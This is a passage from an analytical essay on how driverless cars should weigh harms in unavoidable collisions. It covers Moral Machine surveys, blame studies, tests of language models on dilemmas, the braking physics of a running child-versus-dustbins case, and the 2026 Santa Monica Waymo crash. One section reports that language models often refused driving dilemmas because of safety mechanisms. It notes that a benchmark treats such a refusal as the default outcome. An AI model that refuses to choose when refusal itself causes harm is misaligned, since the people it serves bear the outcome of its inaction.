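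The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the characters' age, sex and number, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were crossing legally. Varying many factors at once let the researchers estimate the effect of each, averaged over the others. They measured each effect as the probability of sparing characters with a feature minus the probability of sparing characters with its opposite. For young people over elderly people, the difference was 0.49. If the two probabilities add up to 1, players spared the young about three times in four.

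The three strongest preferences were for people over pets, more lives over fewer, and young over old. None of the dilemmas made people choose between a child and an object, and the nearest comparison is people against pets. The preference for a child over an adult in the prime of life was much weaker than the preference for young over old. The probability of being spared was only 0.15 higher for a girl on her own than for an adult.

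These preferences varied by country. Players in a group of mostly Latin American and French-influenced countries favoured people over pets less strongly than players elsewhere did. Players in a group that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had a much weaker preference for the young. A worldwide average therefore describes some countries badly. However, sorting players by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference.

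Players chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word, though they think the players resemble the people likely to adopt driverless cars first. The design has a bigger limitation for the problem of the uncertain shape, because the game told players exactly who each character was and who would die. Even if a player would always save a child from certain death, we don't know what they would want the car to do about a 1% chance that the shape is a child, or a 2% chance that the child will die.

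Awad and colleagues compare the results with the German ethics commission's rules. The preference for people over pets fits Rule 7's priority for human life, but the preference for the young conflicts with Rule 9's ban on distinctions by age. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but they don't conclude that Germany should change Rule 9.

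### When equal treatment is an option

Players of the Moral Machine could not ask the car to ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this had produced much of the apparent preference for treating people unequally. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. Some respondents had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The others had a third option, to treat the lives of both equally.

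The first group gave much the same answers as players of the Moral Machine. In the second, most people chose the third option, equal treatment, on every question about personal features. About 80% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. The contrast was greatest for sex. When people had to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% preferred equal treatment when it was available. But most people still wanted the car to save more lives rather than fewer.

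In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. They suggested that few people would choose the third option if it said that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In a second survey, of 843 Americans, the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it in questions about sex, fitness and social status. But the wording mattered, because support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points for half of the questions.

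The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from sliders that players could move after a session. Each slider covered one factor, and its midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 players, the preferences for people over pets, for more lives, for the young and for those crossing legally stayed strong. For sex and fitness, the most common position was the midpoint. The only clear reversal was for social status. Players had tended to save high-status characters in the game but chose equal treatment on the slider.

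The sliders are better evidence than the forced choices, but they are also biased. Each started at an estimate of the player's preference based on the choices just made, and a player who left it there counted as agreeing. When the team looked only at sliders that players had moved, it found much the same pattern. But a player who has just saved several children may want to stay consistent, and the players were self-selected. Bigman and Gray's samples were smaller but more representative, so it is still unclear what the public thinks about age or about sacrificing occupants.

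None of this affects the choice between the child and the dustbins, because a person who wants all lives treated equally still has no reason to hit a child to spare a dustbin.

### Blame for a person and for a robot

People might accept a choice from a machine that they would condemn in a human driver. Malle and Scheutz tested this in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* with a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. A repairman, a repair robot or an artificial intelligence (AI) system can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Online participants learned what the agent did and rated how much blame it deserved on a slider from none to the most possible.

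Pictures showed the robot as either mechanical or humanoid. The table gives the average blame assigned to the human and to the mechanical robot in two of the three experiments, when the story used neutral wording.

| Experiment | Agent | Blame for intervening | Blame for not intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (633 people) | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First (633 people) | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
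| Third (423 people) | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third (423 people) | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the human more for killing one miner than for letting four die. They blamed the mechanical robot more for letting the four die. They blamed the humanoid robot and the AI system in a pattern similar to the human's. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical appearance makes people see a robot as more rational and less subject to guilt, so they expect it to save more people.

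If this pattern holds for drivers and cars, a human driver who steers a passenger into the wall to spare a child may get more blame than one who brakes straight ahead. A driverless car, which looks nothing like a person, might get more blame for staying in its lane than for swerving. But the pattern may not carry over, because the miners' deaths were certain and the intervention saved four people but killed one, whereas the wall case involves one person on each side and small risks.

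The evidence for the difference is weak. The second experiment, the largest with 941 people, did not reproduce the result. Participants blamed every kind of agent more for intervening, though the gap was a little smaller for the mechanical robot than for the human. In the third experiment, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). The evidence that appearance matters is even weaker. In the first experiment, only the mechanical robot differed significantly from the human, but the difference between the mechanical and humanoid robots was not significant (p = 0.11).

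The difference between human and robot also disappeared when the first experiment's story described the agent as directing the train "toward the single miner". Between 23% and 36% of participants rejected the idea of blaming a machine at all. Some of them set the slider to zero, which lowers a machine's average blame without showing that they approved of its choice. After a real crash, such people would presumably blame the manufacturer, but these ratings don't measure blame for the manufacturer.

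### Blame in everyday cases

Most household and care robots will face smaller conflicts far more often than fatal ones. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) had a robotic head called Immanuel describe four dilemmas to 30 students and ask what they thought of its "colleagues'" decisions. An experimenter sitting behind each student secretly controlled the conversation.

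One dilemma was the coal mine. In the others, a care robot could lie to an elderly man to make him exercise, a childcare robot could let a ten-year-old watch a film a parent had forbidden, and a shopping robot could give a cashier's mistaken overpayment to an orphanage. The table shows the median blame for each decision, on a scale up to 100.

| Dilemma | Decision assigned to utilitarianism | Blame | Alternative | Blame |
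|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Lie to the man | 35 | Don't lie | 10 |
| Childcare | Allow the film | 80 | Obey the parent | 0 |
| Shopping | Donate the money | 70 | Return it | 0 |
| Coal mine | Divert the train | 30 | Don't divert it | 50 |

A robot that always made the utilitarian choice would receive 215 points of blame (35 + 80 + 70 + 30). One that followed familiar rules, such as not lying and not causing harm, would receive 60 (10 + 0 + 0 + 50), and one that ranked values such as conformity and tradition would receive between 40 and 65. Wächter and Lindner conclude that companion robots may do better with rules or values than with utilitarian calculations.

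Most of the 215 comes from the two everyday cases, which rest on a crude idea of utilitarianism. Wächter and Lindner assume that a utilitarian robot would allow the film because the child would enjoy it, and donate the money because an orphanage has more people than a checkout. A more careful utilitarian would also count the cashier's loss, the possible harm to the child and the damage to everyone's trust in robots. If that led it to return the money and obey the parent, its total would be 35 + 0 + 0 + 30 = 65, about the same as the other two. Pickering and Burnham's comparison has the same flaw in reverse, because it made utilitarianism look good by using a crude version of Kant.

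The value-based robot also had an unfair advantage, because Wächter and Lindner derived its ranking of values from the same blame ratings they then used to score it. Only about 15 students rated each decision, and the difference in the coal mine was not significant. The study did not reproduce the earlier finding that people blame a humanoid robot more for diverting the train. It does support the more modest conclusion that people can have firm views about small duties, such as returning money, and that a designer who leaves those duties out of the robot's calculations will build a robot that people resent.

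### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Some newer robots and cars use models developed from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested how 75 versions of language models choose in thousands of dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine. Takemoto calculated the same nine preferences for each model as for the human players, then measured the overall distance, D, between the model's preferences and the players'.

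Larger models came closer to the human averages. With S as the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, the relation was roughly

D ∝ S^−0.10

A model ten times larger therefore has a distance about 21% smaller (10^−0.10 = 0.79). Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size explained only half of the variation. Models that reason at length before answering also had smaller distances, especially among small models. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the newest may behave differently.

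A model that matches the players more closely is not necessarily more ethical. The human averages include preferences for women, for fit people and for high-status characters, though players rejected the preference for status when they had a slider. A model that gave these features no weight would comply with German law but score worse than one that copied the players. A single measure of distance from the players can also hide the preference that matters most here, because a model could match them closely on eight preferences and still put too little weight on people over pets.

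Models also sometimes decline to choose. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that they often refused to answer driving dilemmas in initial tests because of built-in safety mechanisms. Refusing may be sensible in a chat, but if the planner in the running case returned no answer and nothing else applied the brakes, the car would hit the child at 14 m/s. The benchmark *CORDA* (2026) therefore counts a refusal as a choice of whatever happens by default.

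*CORDA* includes some prompts that give the model a ranked list of moral rules and test whether it follows them strictly, rather than whether it agrees with the public. In one example, the model can push a large person off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five people. The list first prohibits direct physical harm to humans and then prescribes minimising the number harmed, so a model that follows the ranking should refuse to push. This is lexical priority written in ordinary language. Checking whether a model obeys it is more useful to a regulator than knowing how closely the model resembles an average internet user.

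A text prompt identifies the victims, whereas a robot would have to recognise them from images, which makes its task harder. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that images can also make models' moral reasoning worse. Instructions may matter too. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) examined how models' answers depend on the persona they are told to adopt. A manufacturer would therefore need to test the whole system, including its cameras and fixed instructions. Time is another obstacle, because the car in the running case has only 0.1 s to spare, and Takemoto gave the reasoning models half as many dilemmas because they took longer to answer.

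### Whether public preferences should guide design

Awad and colleagues offer a practical argument for consulting the public. Even if ethicists agreed on how cars should choose, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the answer and refused to use the cars. Driverless cars also impose risks on people who never buy one, which gives those people a claim to be heard. Awad and colleagues don't think public opinion alone should decide the matter, and they hope governments will hold proper consultations.

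Sütfeld and colleagues give preferences a larger role. Keeling had suggested using one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, which judges principles by whether people could reasonably reject them. Sütfeld and colleagues reply that there is no agreement on which theory is best, and that utilitarianism might require a car to aim for the cyclist with a helmet. Data on people's choices could help to decide between conflicting theories. They could also draw attention to things that theories neglect, such as the value of animals, and provide starting numbers for a planner. Each factor has its own visible number, so designers could then remove any factor that the law forbids, such as age.

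The case against relying on people's choices is that those choices may not be right. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made players choose between black and white people. The results might well show a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. Sütfeld and colleagues can answer that designers would remove race from the model, just as they would remove age. But the designers would then need another standard to decide which preferences to keep, and they would use that standard, rather than the survey, to settle the hard questions.

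The proposal to take starting numbers from these experiments has a technical problem too. In the 2017 paper, Sütfeld and colleagues ask how a car should choose between almost certainly killing a dog and taking a 5% risk of injuring a person, and suggest that values of life could help. But the values in their model measure how reliably people prefer one thing to another, not how much more it matters. Nearly everyone would take 20 euros over 10, so the model would put the two sums far apart, although one is only twice the other. Adding 10 to every obstacle's value would leave all the predictions unchanged but more than quadruple the boy's value, from 2.76 to 12.76, so multiplying such a number by a 2% risk of death gives a meaningless result.

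Designers of a planner need to know how large a risk to a child people would accept to save an object of a given price, and how likely it must be that the shape is a child before the car should swerve. They now have to choose these numbers themselves. Researchers could inform those choices by asking people about both directly, varying the risk and the price instead of the victims. The answers would depend on wording, and people are poor judges of small probabilities, so a regulator should treat the answers as evidence about what the public will tolerate.

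## Whether such dilemmas should guide design

Asking the public better questions about unavoidable collisions is worthwhile only if designers should be planning for such collisions at all. Many critics think the subject distracts from more useful work. The case for planning runs as follows:

1. Driverless cars will sometimes face unavoidable collisions.
2. In some of those collisions, the car will have enough control to choose what it hits.
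3. The makers settle that choice in advance, through the software.
4. People who settle in advance what a dangerous machine will do must be able to justify it.
5. The makers must therefore decide how the car weighs harm.

Most of this argument comes from Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. They add that handing control to an occupant would seldom help, because people take too long to switch their attention to the road. In their view, a maker who leaves such cases out of the software knowingly gives up responsibility for what happens. Nyholm and Smids are also leading critics of comparing these crashes with the trolley problem. That criticism is consistent with the argument, which concludes that makers must decide how the car weighs harm but does not depend on trolley problems being a good way to decide.

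### How rare the cases are

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that people in the car and technology industries dismiss such dilemmas as very unlikely. In Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?*, Samuel Schwartz replies that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide by some estimates, so even one dilemma every 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year.

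The rate of one case in 12 billion miles is only an example, and the total is for the whole world. A company with 10,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would average one such case every 24 years. A small company might reasonably decide not to spend years on the tunnel problem, but the rarity of these cases is a poor reason to leave out a ranking of people above property, which takes little work to add to a planner that already compares paths.

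Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, is sceptical about trolley cases but rejects the objection that they are too rare to matter. They will eventually occur, and the car has to behave in some way when they do. For example, Gerdes and Thornton's steering formula would send the car straight into the child if nobody added a penalty or a constraint for hitting people.

Noah Goodall, who devised the case of the helmeted motorcyclist, has also objected that a real car has more than two options. In a tunnel, it might swerve as far as it can without touching the wall, in case the child moves out of the way. He is right, but extra options give the planner more harms to compare, which makes it more important to decide how the car weighs harm.

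### Whether the car can really choose

Himmelreich's own objection is to premise 2. When one part of a car fails, others are likely to fail too, so a car that has lost its brakes may not be able to choose anything. A car that is working properly but going fast enough to be sure of killing its occupant against a wall probably cannot steer well enough to choose. A slower car can choose, but then hitting the pedestrian might kill them while hitting the wall would only injure the occupant, and trolley cases usually need the harms to be equal.

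Himmelreich presents this as a worry, since it depends on engineering facts that he cannot settle. It is a serious problem for the tunnel case, in which either the child or the occupant is certain to die, but it hardly affects the running case, where the unequal harms are the only reason to swerve.

Davnall's argument for braking in a straight line is harder to answer. A rolling tyre grips better than a sliding one, and it starts to slide once the total force on it exceeds a limit. Braking and steering both add to that force, so the harder a car steers, the less it can brake without risking a skid or spin.

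In the running case, the limit corresponds to 8 m/s². Suppose the car uses 5.9 m/s² for steering, just enough to clear the shape. The steering and braking forces act at right angles, which leaves √(8² − 5.9²), or about 5.4 m/s², for braking. By the time the car has moved across, it has slowed to about 10 m/s. The running case makes the harsher assumption that it doesn't slow at all. Either way, it hits the dustbins faster than the 6 m/s at which it would have hit the child.

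That is a good exchange if the swerve works. If it fails, the car may skid into the child at close to 50 km/h, with about a 30% risk of death instead of the 2% risk from braking. Swerving is therefore safer for the child only if it fails less than about 7% of the time (0.02 ÷ 0.30), or roughly 1 time in 15.

Davnall discusses a case that favours swerving even more: an empty car is on a straight road with flat verges, and the only person nearby steps in front of it. She still favours braking, because to swerve, the car would have to be sure that the road's grip was consistent and that the verge hid no bump or ditch. That requirement is too strict, since 93% confidence would be enough on the figures above. But Davnall argues from physics, not from a measured failure rate, so a manufacturer would have to find out how often its own cars fail on both wet and dry roads.

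Her argument is stronger against swerving into the wall. She cites research that puts a driver's risk of death at 3% in a frontal impact at 30 mph (48 km/h) and 25% in an impact on the driver's side, which a spin might cause. The car in the wall case is travelling slightly faster than 30 mph. If the occupant's risk is 3% rather than the illustrative 1%, swerving scores 302,000 euros, and a planner that minimises expected harm brakes and hits the child instead.

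Davnall also argues that the car could get enough information about the possible victims only by creating new dangers. To identify a pedestrian as drunk or as having a criminal record, for example, it would need constant access to private data about everyone on the street. Distinguishing a child from a dustbin requires only the car's own sensors, though these are imperfect.

She limits her conclusion to single-vehicle crashes. In one of her harder cases, a tarpaulin blows into the road while a large truck is following too closely. The car should not brake so hard that the truck hits it, but it can apply that rule only if it can identify the object as a tarpaulin. She would still have the car err on the side of caution about anything in front of it. So even a policy of braking in lane has to specify how the car should respond to objects it cannot identify with confidence.

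### What trolley cases leave out

Nyholm and Smids accept that makers must decide, but they give three reasons why the literature on trolley cases is a poor guide. One is that a trolley case involves a single person who chooses on the spot and may consider only a few facts, while decisions about cars fall to engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and citizens, who have plenty of time and can consider anything they think relevant.

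Trolley cases also differ from real collisions in how they treat responsibility. A philosophy teacher can tell students to ignore whether they would go to prison for pushing a man off a bridge, but a manufacturer can't ignore the law. Nyholm adds, following the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, that the people on the trolley tracks are all equally innocent, whereas in traffic one person's recklessness may have caused the danger. It can then seem fair for that person to bear more of the risk. This matters a great deal when the choice is between two adults. It matters much less between a child and a dustbin, because the dustbin has no claim to be spared at the child's expense and a four-year-old is not reckless in the sense that would reduce the child's own claim.

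The third difference is risk. Nyholm and Smids imagine a truck veering towards a car carrying five people. The car can escape only by mounting a pavement where an elderly man is walking. It is uncertain how heavy the truck is, whether its driver will brake, how slippery the road is, how frail the man is and whether he will jump clear. Many people might refuse to hit him if he were certain to die but accept a 1% risk of killing him to save the five. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes.

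Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies with the standard model of decisions under risk. The car should choose the action a that maximises

Σ cr(ω) × u(a, ω)

where each ω is a way the world might be, cr(ω) is how confident the car is in it, and u(a, ω) is the moral value of the outcome if the car does a. Suppose there is an even chance that the shape in the running case is a child. The car's confidence is then 50% that the shape is a bin, 49% that it is a child who would survive the impact, and 1% that it is a child who would die. This is the sum of expected harm in a broader form, because u can also reflect whether somebody was killed or merely allowed to die. Keeling's point is that trolley cases help with u and were never meant to supply cr. There is no use in calculating expected value before deciding what has value.

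Davnall denies that the two questions can be separated so neatly. She borrows an example from Barbara Fried, in which a city council is deciding whether to build a stadium, and construction carries a small risk of killing a worker. The council argues about how much to spend on safety, not about how many lives a season of sport is worth, so its question is about risk from the start.

The running case suggests that Keeling's reply is correct but incomplete. Everyone agrees that a child's death is worse than the loss of a museum piece, but this doesn't establish how much worse, which the formula requires. A planner that adds up expected harm and one that uses lexical priority both rank the child's death as worse, yet only the first would hit the child to save the museum piece.

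Dilemmas can include risk, though. Krügel tested a "continuous trolley problem", which replaces guaranteed outcomes with different levels of risk. Participants were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users, and did not simply want the car to avoid collisions. This suggests that people may be less reluctant to ride in a self-sacrificing car when the sacrifice is only a risk.

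### What Keeling defends and what he concedes

Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law. No real gas consists of particles that take up no space, but the law still shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related. In the same way, an unrealistic case can show whether some feature of an action makes a moral difference. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* similarly argues that critics must say which difference prevents a conclusion about trolleys from applying to cars, rather than just call the cases unrealistic.

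Keeling answers a paper by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, who wrote that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm and that better cars are "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas". Keeling agrees that the dilemmas won't make cars better at avoiding harm, but thinks they have a different use, which is that they can show that harm is not all that matters. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and a driverless car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. If only harm mattered, the car would have to do it. Keeling thinks it would be acceptable for the car to brake instead, because there is a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it.

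The example counts against the view that only harm matters, but De Freitas and his colleagues made the weaker claim that avoiding harm is the *main* safety goal. The example also has little bearing on the running case, because the car will harm something whichever way it goes, and the difference between doing and allowing harm cannot justify sparing the dustbins instead of the child.

Keeling concedes that trolley cases cannot provide the whole answer, since real crashes have morally relevant features that the cases omit. He also concedes that they fail as instructions for a car. He discusses an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben, which compares everyone's chance of survival under each action and picks the action whose worst-off person has the best chance. A car will not have those probabilities, or even the number of people involved. Keeling also accepts the objection that explicit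 rules of this kind do not fit the neural networks that engineers increasingly use, and he calls it decisive. Leben's rule shares lexical priority's problem with small risks, since the slightest chance that the shape is a child would require the car to destroy the museum piece.

We can still distinguish a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing, from a *criterion of rightness*, which explains why a choice is right. Keeling wants philosophers to supply the criterion and then work with engineers on the design. Neural networks do not remove the need for this work, because their makers still choose the training data and the penalties. EthicAR's designers, for example, chose to deduct as many points from the agent for leaving the road as for hitting a pedestrian.

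### Specification, test and experiment

Part of the dispute comes from treating three uses of a dilemma as one. One use is as a specification, where engineers write the answer to the dilemma into the software, such as a rule to swerve if there is a child ahead and a row of dustbins to the side. Keeling is right to give up this use. The rule doesn't cover a pram, a wet road or a shape with a 5% chance of being a child, and no list of rules could cover every case.

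Engineers can use a dilemma as a test without assuming anything about how the planner works, because they only simulate the situation and look at what the car does. A planner that hits a plainly visible child when it could reliably swerve into some dustbins instead has failed, whether it uses a formula or a neural network. Goodall accepts this use of dilemmas, and his example of the helmeted motorcyclist tests the policy of minimising harm. Pickering and Burnham's "Kantian" planner fails an even easier test, because it drives its occupants into a barrier when the other path is empty. De Freitas and another group of colleagues later proposed changing the dilemmas to test a car's common sense in realistic traffic, as part of checking whether it can follow the rules of the road.

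A test needs an answer that people already agree on, so the case of the child and the dustbins is a better test than the tunnel case. Passing it doesn't prove much, though, because a car that swerves at every upright shape would also pass.

A dilemma can also serve as an experiment in which one factor changes while everything else stays the same. Replacing the dustbins with a museum piece isolates the effect of price, and replacing them with a wall isolates the effect of danger to the occupant. Philosophers originally used trolley cases this way, comparing pairs to find the principle behind a difference in judgement. Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, which Keeling offers as something designers could use, came from such comparisons. Roughly, it allows a death that is part of the event that saves a larger number of people, but not a death that is merely a means to saving them. However,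 people's judgements about strange cases may depend on morally irrelevant details, a worry Himmelreich takes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan.

### Ordinary driving

Himmelreich thinks the more important moral questions arise at left turns, busy junctions and crossings with poor visibility. A human driver who is unsure whether someone will step out slows down a bit, but a programmer has to specify by how much, and every car with the same software will then slow by that amount.

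A small change in everyday driving could matter more than all the dilemmas combined. Suppose a million cars each pass ten such crossings a day, or 3.65 billion a year. If driving slightly faster adds a one in 100 million chance of killing someone at each crossing, about 37 more people would die every year. If Schwartz's 1,000 dilemmas a year each put someone at a 2% risk of death, 20 people would die worldwide. Both risks are invented for illustration.

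Copying human drivers would not settle how cars should behave, because Himmelreich notes that whether drivers yield varies with the pedestrian's age, race and income. Liability law would not settle it either. He explains that damages in the United States depend on the income a victim's dependants lose, so on that principle alone, harm to a small child, who has no income or dependants, would hardly count.

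Goodall would replace dilemmas with risk management, in which the car calculates expected harm all the time, not only before a crash. He cites a Google patent about a car waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. Moving to the left lane would give the car a better view but carry a small risk of hitting another car in its blind spot, so the software weighs the better view against that risk. Such a calculation produces a choice in every situation, and engineers can inspect and adjust it.

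Goodall's approach is also the utility-based approach under another name, so it needs the same values. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (Gibea and Uszkai, 2026) makes this criticism using the example of European limits on bull bars, which shifted some risk from pedestrians to the people in cars and so required somebody to judge that the shift was fair. Goodall acknowledges the problem. A car that moves away from a truck on its left and closer to a small car on its right may lower the total risk, but it puts the small car's driver in more danger without that driver's consent. He also suggests that the value placed on a life should rise faster than the risk of death, which would give the child's 2% risk more weight than ordinary multiplication does.

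Gibea and Uszkai want cars to have a working version of *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which they describe as context-dependent judgement learned from experience. They point out that a car that sees a child alone on the pavement should not drive into other cars just because the child might run out. That is sensible, but a maker still has to decide how likely the child must be to run out before the car reacts, and the concept of practical wisdom does not specify that probability.

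### Scoring a whole trajectory by people's reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, offer a way to judge everyday driving in more detail. Their method does not plan a path. It scores paths that a planner has already produced by how well each one fits the reasons of the people affected. With one reason per person, the score of a trajectory T is

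S(T) = B × Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(T)

Fᵢ(T) measures how well the trajectory satisfies person i on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over every moment. The weight wᵢ is that person's importance, and B penalises unequal weights, falling to zero if anyone's weight is zero.

Suryana and colleagues use the example of a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, on a road with no oncoming traffic where double solid lines forbid overtaking. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants plenty of room and no car lingering behind. They compared staying behind with overtaking at a small, medium or large distance. With equal weights, the closest pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but the ranking changed a great deal with the weights.

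The trajectory that passed closest to the cyclist won, which should worry cyclists. One possible reason is that averaging over time hides brief dangers. If one second of a 20-second trajectory scores zero for safety and the rest scores one, the average is still 0.95. The safety score also falls very slowly as the car gets closer. If the cyclist's safe distance were 1.5 m, touching the cyclist would still score e^(−0.2 × 1.5), or 0.74. In the running case, the harm to the child happens in an instant, so a method like this would need to score the worst moment as well as the average.

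The factor B doesn't help either. For any given set of weights, it is the same for every trajectory, so it can't change which one the method selects. It only discourages designers from choosing lopsided weights. The method does make those weights visible, which is useful when people disagree about them. *Goodness behind a wheel*, on moral judgement in realistic traffic simulations, describes a "hybrid" approach to such choices that combines ordinary people's intuitions with experts' judgement.

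### Which objections reach the child and the object

How much the objections matter depends on whether the choice is between a child and an object or between two people.

| Objection | Child against object | Person against person |
|---|---|---|
| The cases are rare | Weak, because the ranking is cheap to add | Stronger, because finding an answer takes much more work |
| Braking in lane is safer | Strong if the swerve fails more than about once in 15 attempts | Stronger, because even a successful swerve endangers somebody |
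| Real outcomes are uncertain | Strong, because the agreed ranking sets no threshold | Strong |
| The cases ignore who caused the danger | Weak | Strong |
| The car knows too little about the victims | Partial, because it needs only a broad category | Strong if the answer depends on personal details |
| Society disagrees about the answer | Weak for the ranking, stronger for the threshold | Strong |

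Himmelreich argues that trolley cases are about one person's moral choice, while society needs a political compromise among people who disagree. Keeling replies that public acceptance is necessary but not sufficient, since the public could accept an immoral rule. Their dispute matters little in the dustbin case, because German law already puts people before property and hardly anyone objects. It matters more when someone has to decide how small a chance that a child is present justifies wrecking an expensive object.

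Premises 1, 3 and 4 therefore hold for the child and the object, and premise 2 holds for cars that can swerve reliably enough. The makers of those cars can tell without a dilemma that the child matters more, but they still need to know how often the swerve fails and how far to trust the detector, and to choose a threshold they can defend in public.

According to Nyholm, the novelist Dorothy Allison refused to say whom she would save if there were only one lifeboat. She thought the proper question was why nobody had provided more. Similarly, we can ask why the car in the running case was doing 50 km/h past a row of dustbins that could hide a small child.

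## Lowering speed, testing the machine and judging a crash

At 50 km/h, the car in the running case needs about 15 m to stop and has only 12.8 m. At a slightly lower speed, it could have stopped before reaching the shape and would not have had to choose what to hit.

### The running case at other speeds

To stop from speed v, the car needs a distance of 0.2v + v² / (2 × 8). The first term is the distance it travels during the reaction time, and the second is the braking distance. At 46 km/h (12.8 m/s), the total is 2.6 + 10.2 = 12.8 m, and the car stops with about 4 cm to spare. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the total is 1.7 + 4.3 = 6.0 m, which leaves almost 7 m. The risks of death in the table come from the curve in the meta-analysis by Hussain and colleagues.

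| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result | Child's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.0 m | Stops 6.8 m short | None |
| 40 km/h | 9.9 m | Stops 2.9 m short | None |
| 46 km/h | 12.8 m | Just stops | None |
| 48 km/h | 13.8 m | Hits the child at 14 km/h | 1% |
| 50 km/h | 15.1 m | Hits the child at 22 km/h | 2% |
| 55 km/h | 17.6 m | Hits the child at 32 km/h | 6% |
| 60 km/h | 20.7 m | Hits the child at 40 km/h | 14% |

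Impact speed rises very steeply once the car's starting speed exceeds 46 km/h. Over a given distance, braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, so a car that starts only 4 km/h faster than that hits at 22 km/h.

The 46 km/h figure has no margin for error. If the car brakes at 7 m/s² instead of 8, the highest speed from which it can stop in time falls to 43 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it falls to 37 km/h. At 30 km/h, the car would still stop in time on that wet road, after 8.6 m.

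At 30 km/h the car also doesn't need to identify the shape. It stops for either a child or a bin, so nobody has to decide how likely the shape must be to be a child before the car wrecks the dustbins, and a false alarm causes only a needless stop. But a child can step out closer than 12.8 m. At 30 km/h, a car with these brakes can't stop in time for a child who appears less than 6 m ahead. That distance falls to 3 m at 20 km/h and 1 m at 10 km/h.

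### What slowing down costs

Choosing a speed past parked cars therefore means weighing harm to a child against delay, if only implicitly. Driving along 50 m of street lined with dustbins and parked cars takes about 2.4 s longer at 30 km/h than at 50. If an occupant's time is worth 15 euros an hour, the delay costs one cent.

In the running case, a 2% risk of killing a child counts as 200,000 euros. On those figures, slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of a child appearing at that distance is above one in 20 million. Counting every grade of injury lowers the threshold to about one in 42 million. Nobody knows the chance for a given street at a given hour, but outside a school in the morning it is surely above that threshold.

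The same calculation doesn't support driving at 30 km/h everywhere. A 10 km trip would take eight minutes longer, at a cost of about 2 euros, so the lower speed would be worthwhile only if the chance of meeting such a child were above one in 100,000 trips. The chance could well be that high in a dense residential area and lower on a fenced main road. The calculation understates the case for slowing down because it leaves out the other people a slower car would endanger less.

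A planner with strict lexical priority for people would drive very slowly, because almost every reduction in speed lowers somebody's risk a little. A designer who prefers rules would do better to set a speed limit, such as one that lets the robot stop before the nearest place where a child could be hiding. Even this rule requires the designer to decide which hiding places count. If every gap between parked cars counts, and a child could step out 1 m ahead, the limit is 10 km/h.

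### The Santa Monica crash

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest official account is the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

The car was empty. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked round to its front and quickly crossed the road. A large SUV, the next vehicle in the queue, stood between her and the approaching car.

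The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, but struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. Her injuries were minor and did not require an ambulance. The road was dry and the weather clear. The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 m) past the point where a 15 mph school zone ended and this one began.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it touched her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h), almost exactly the impact speed in the running case.

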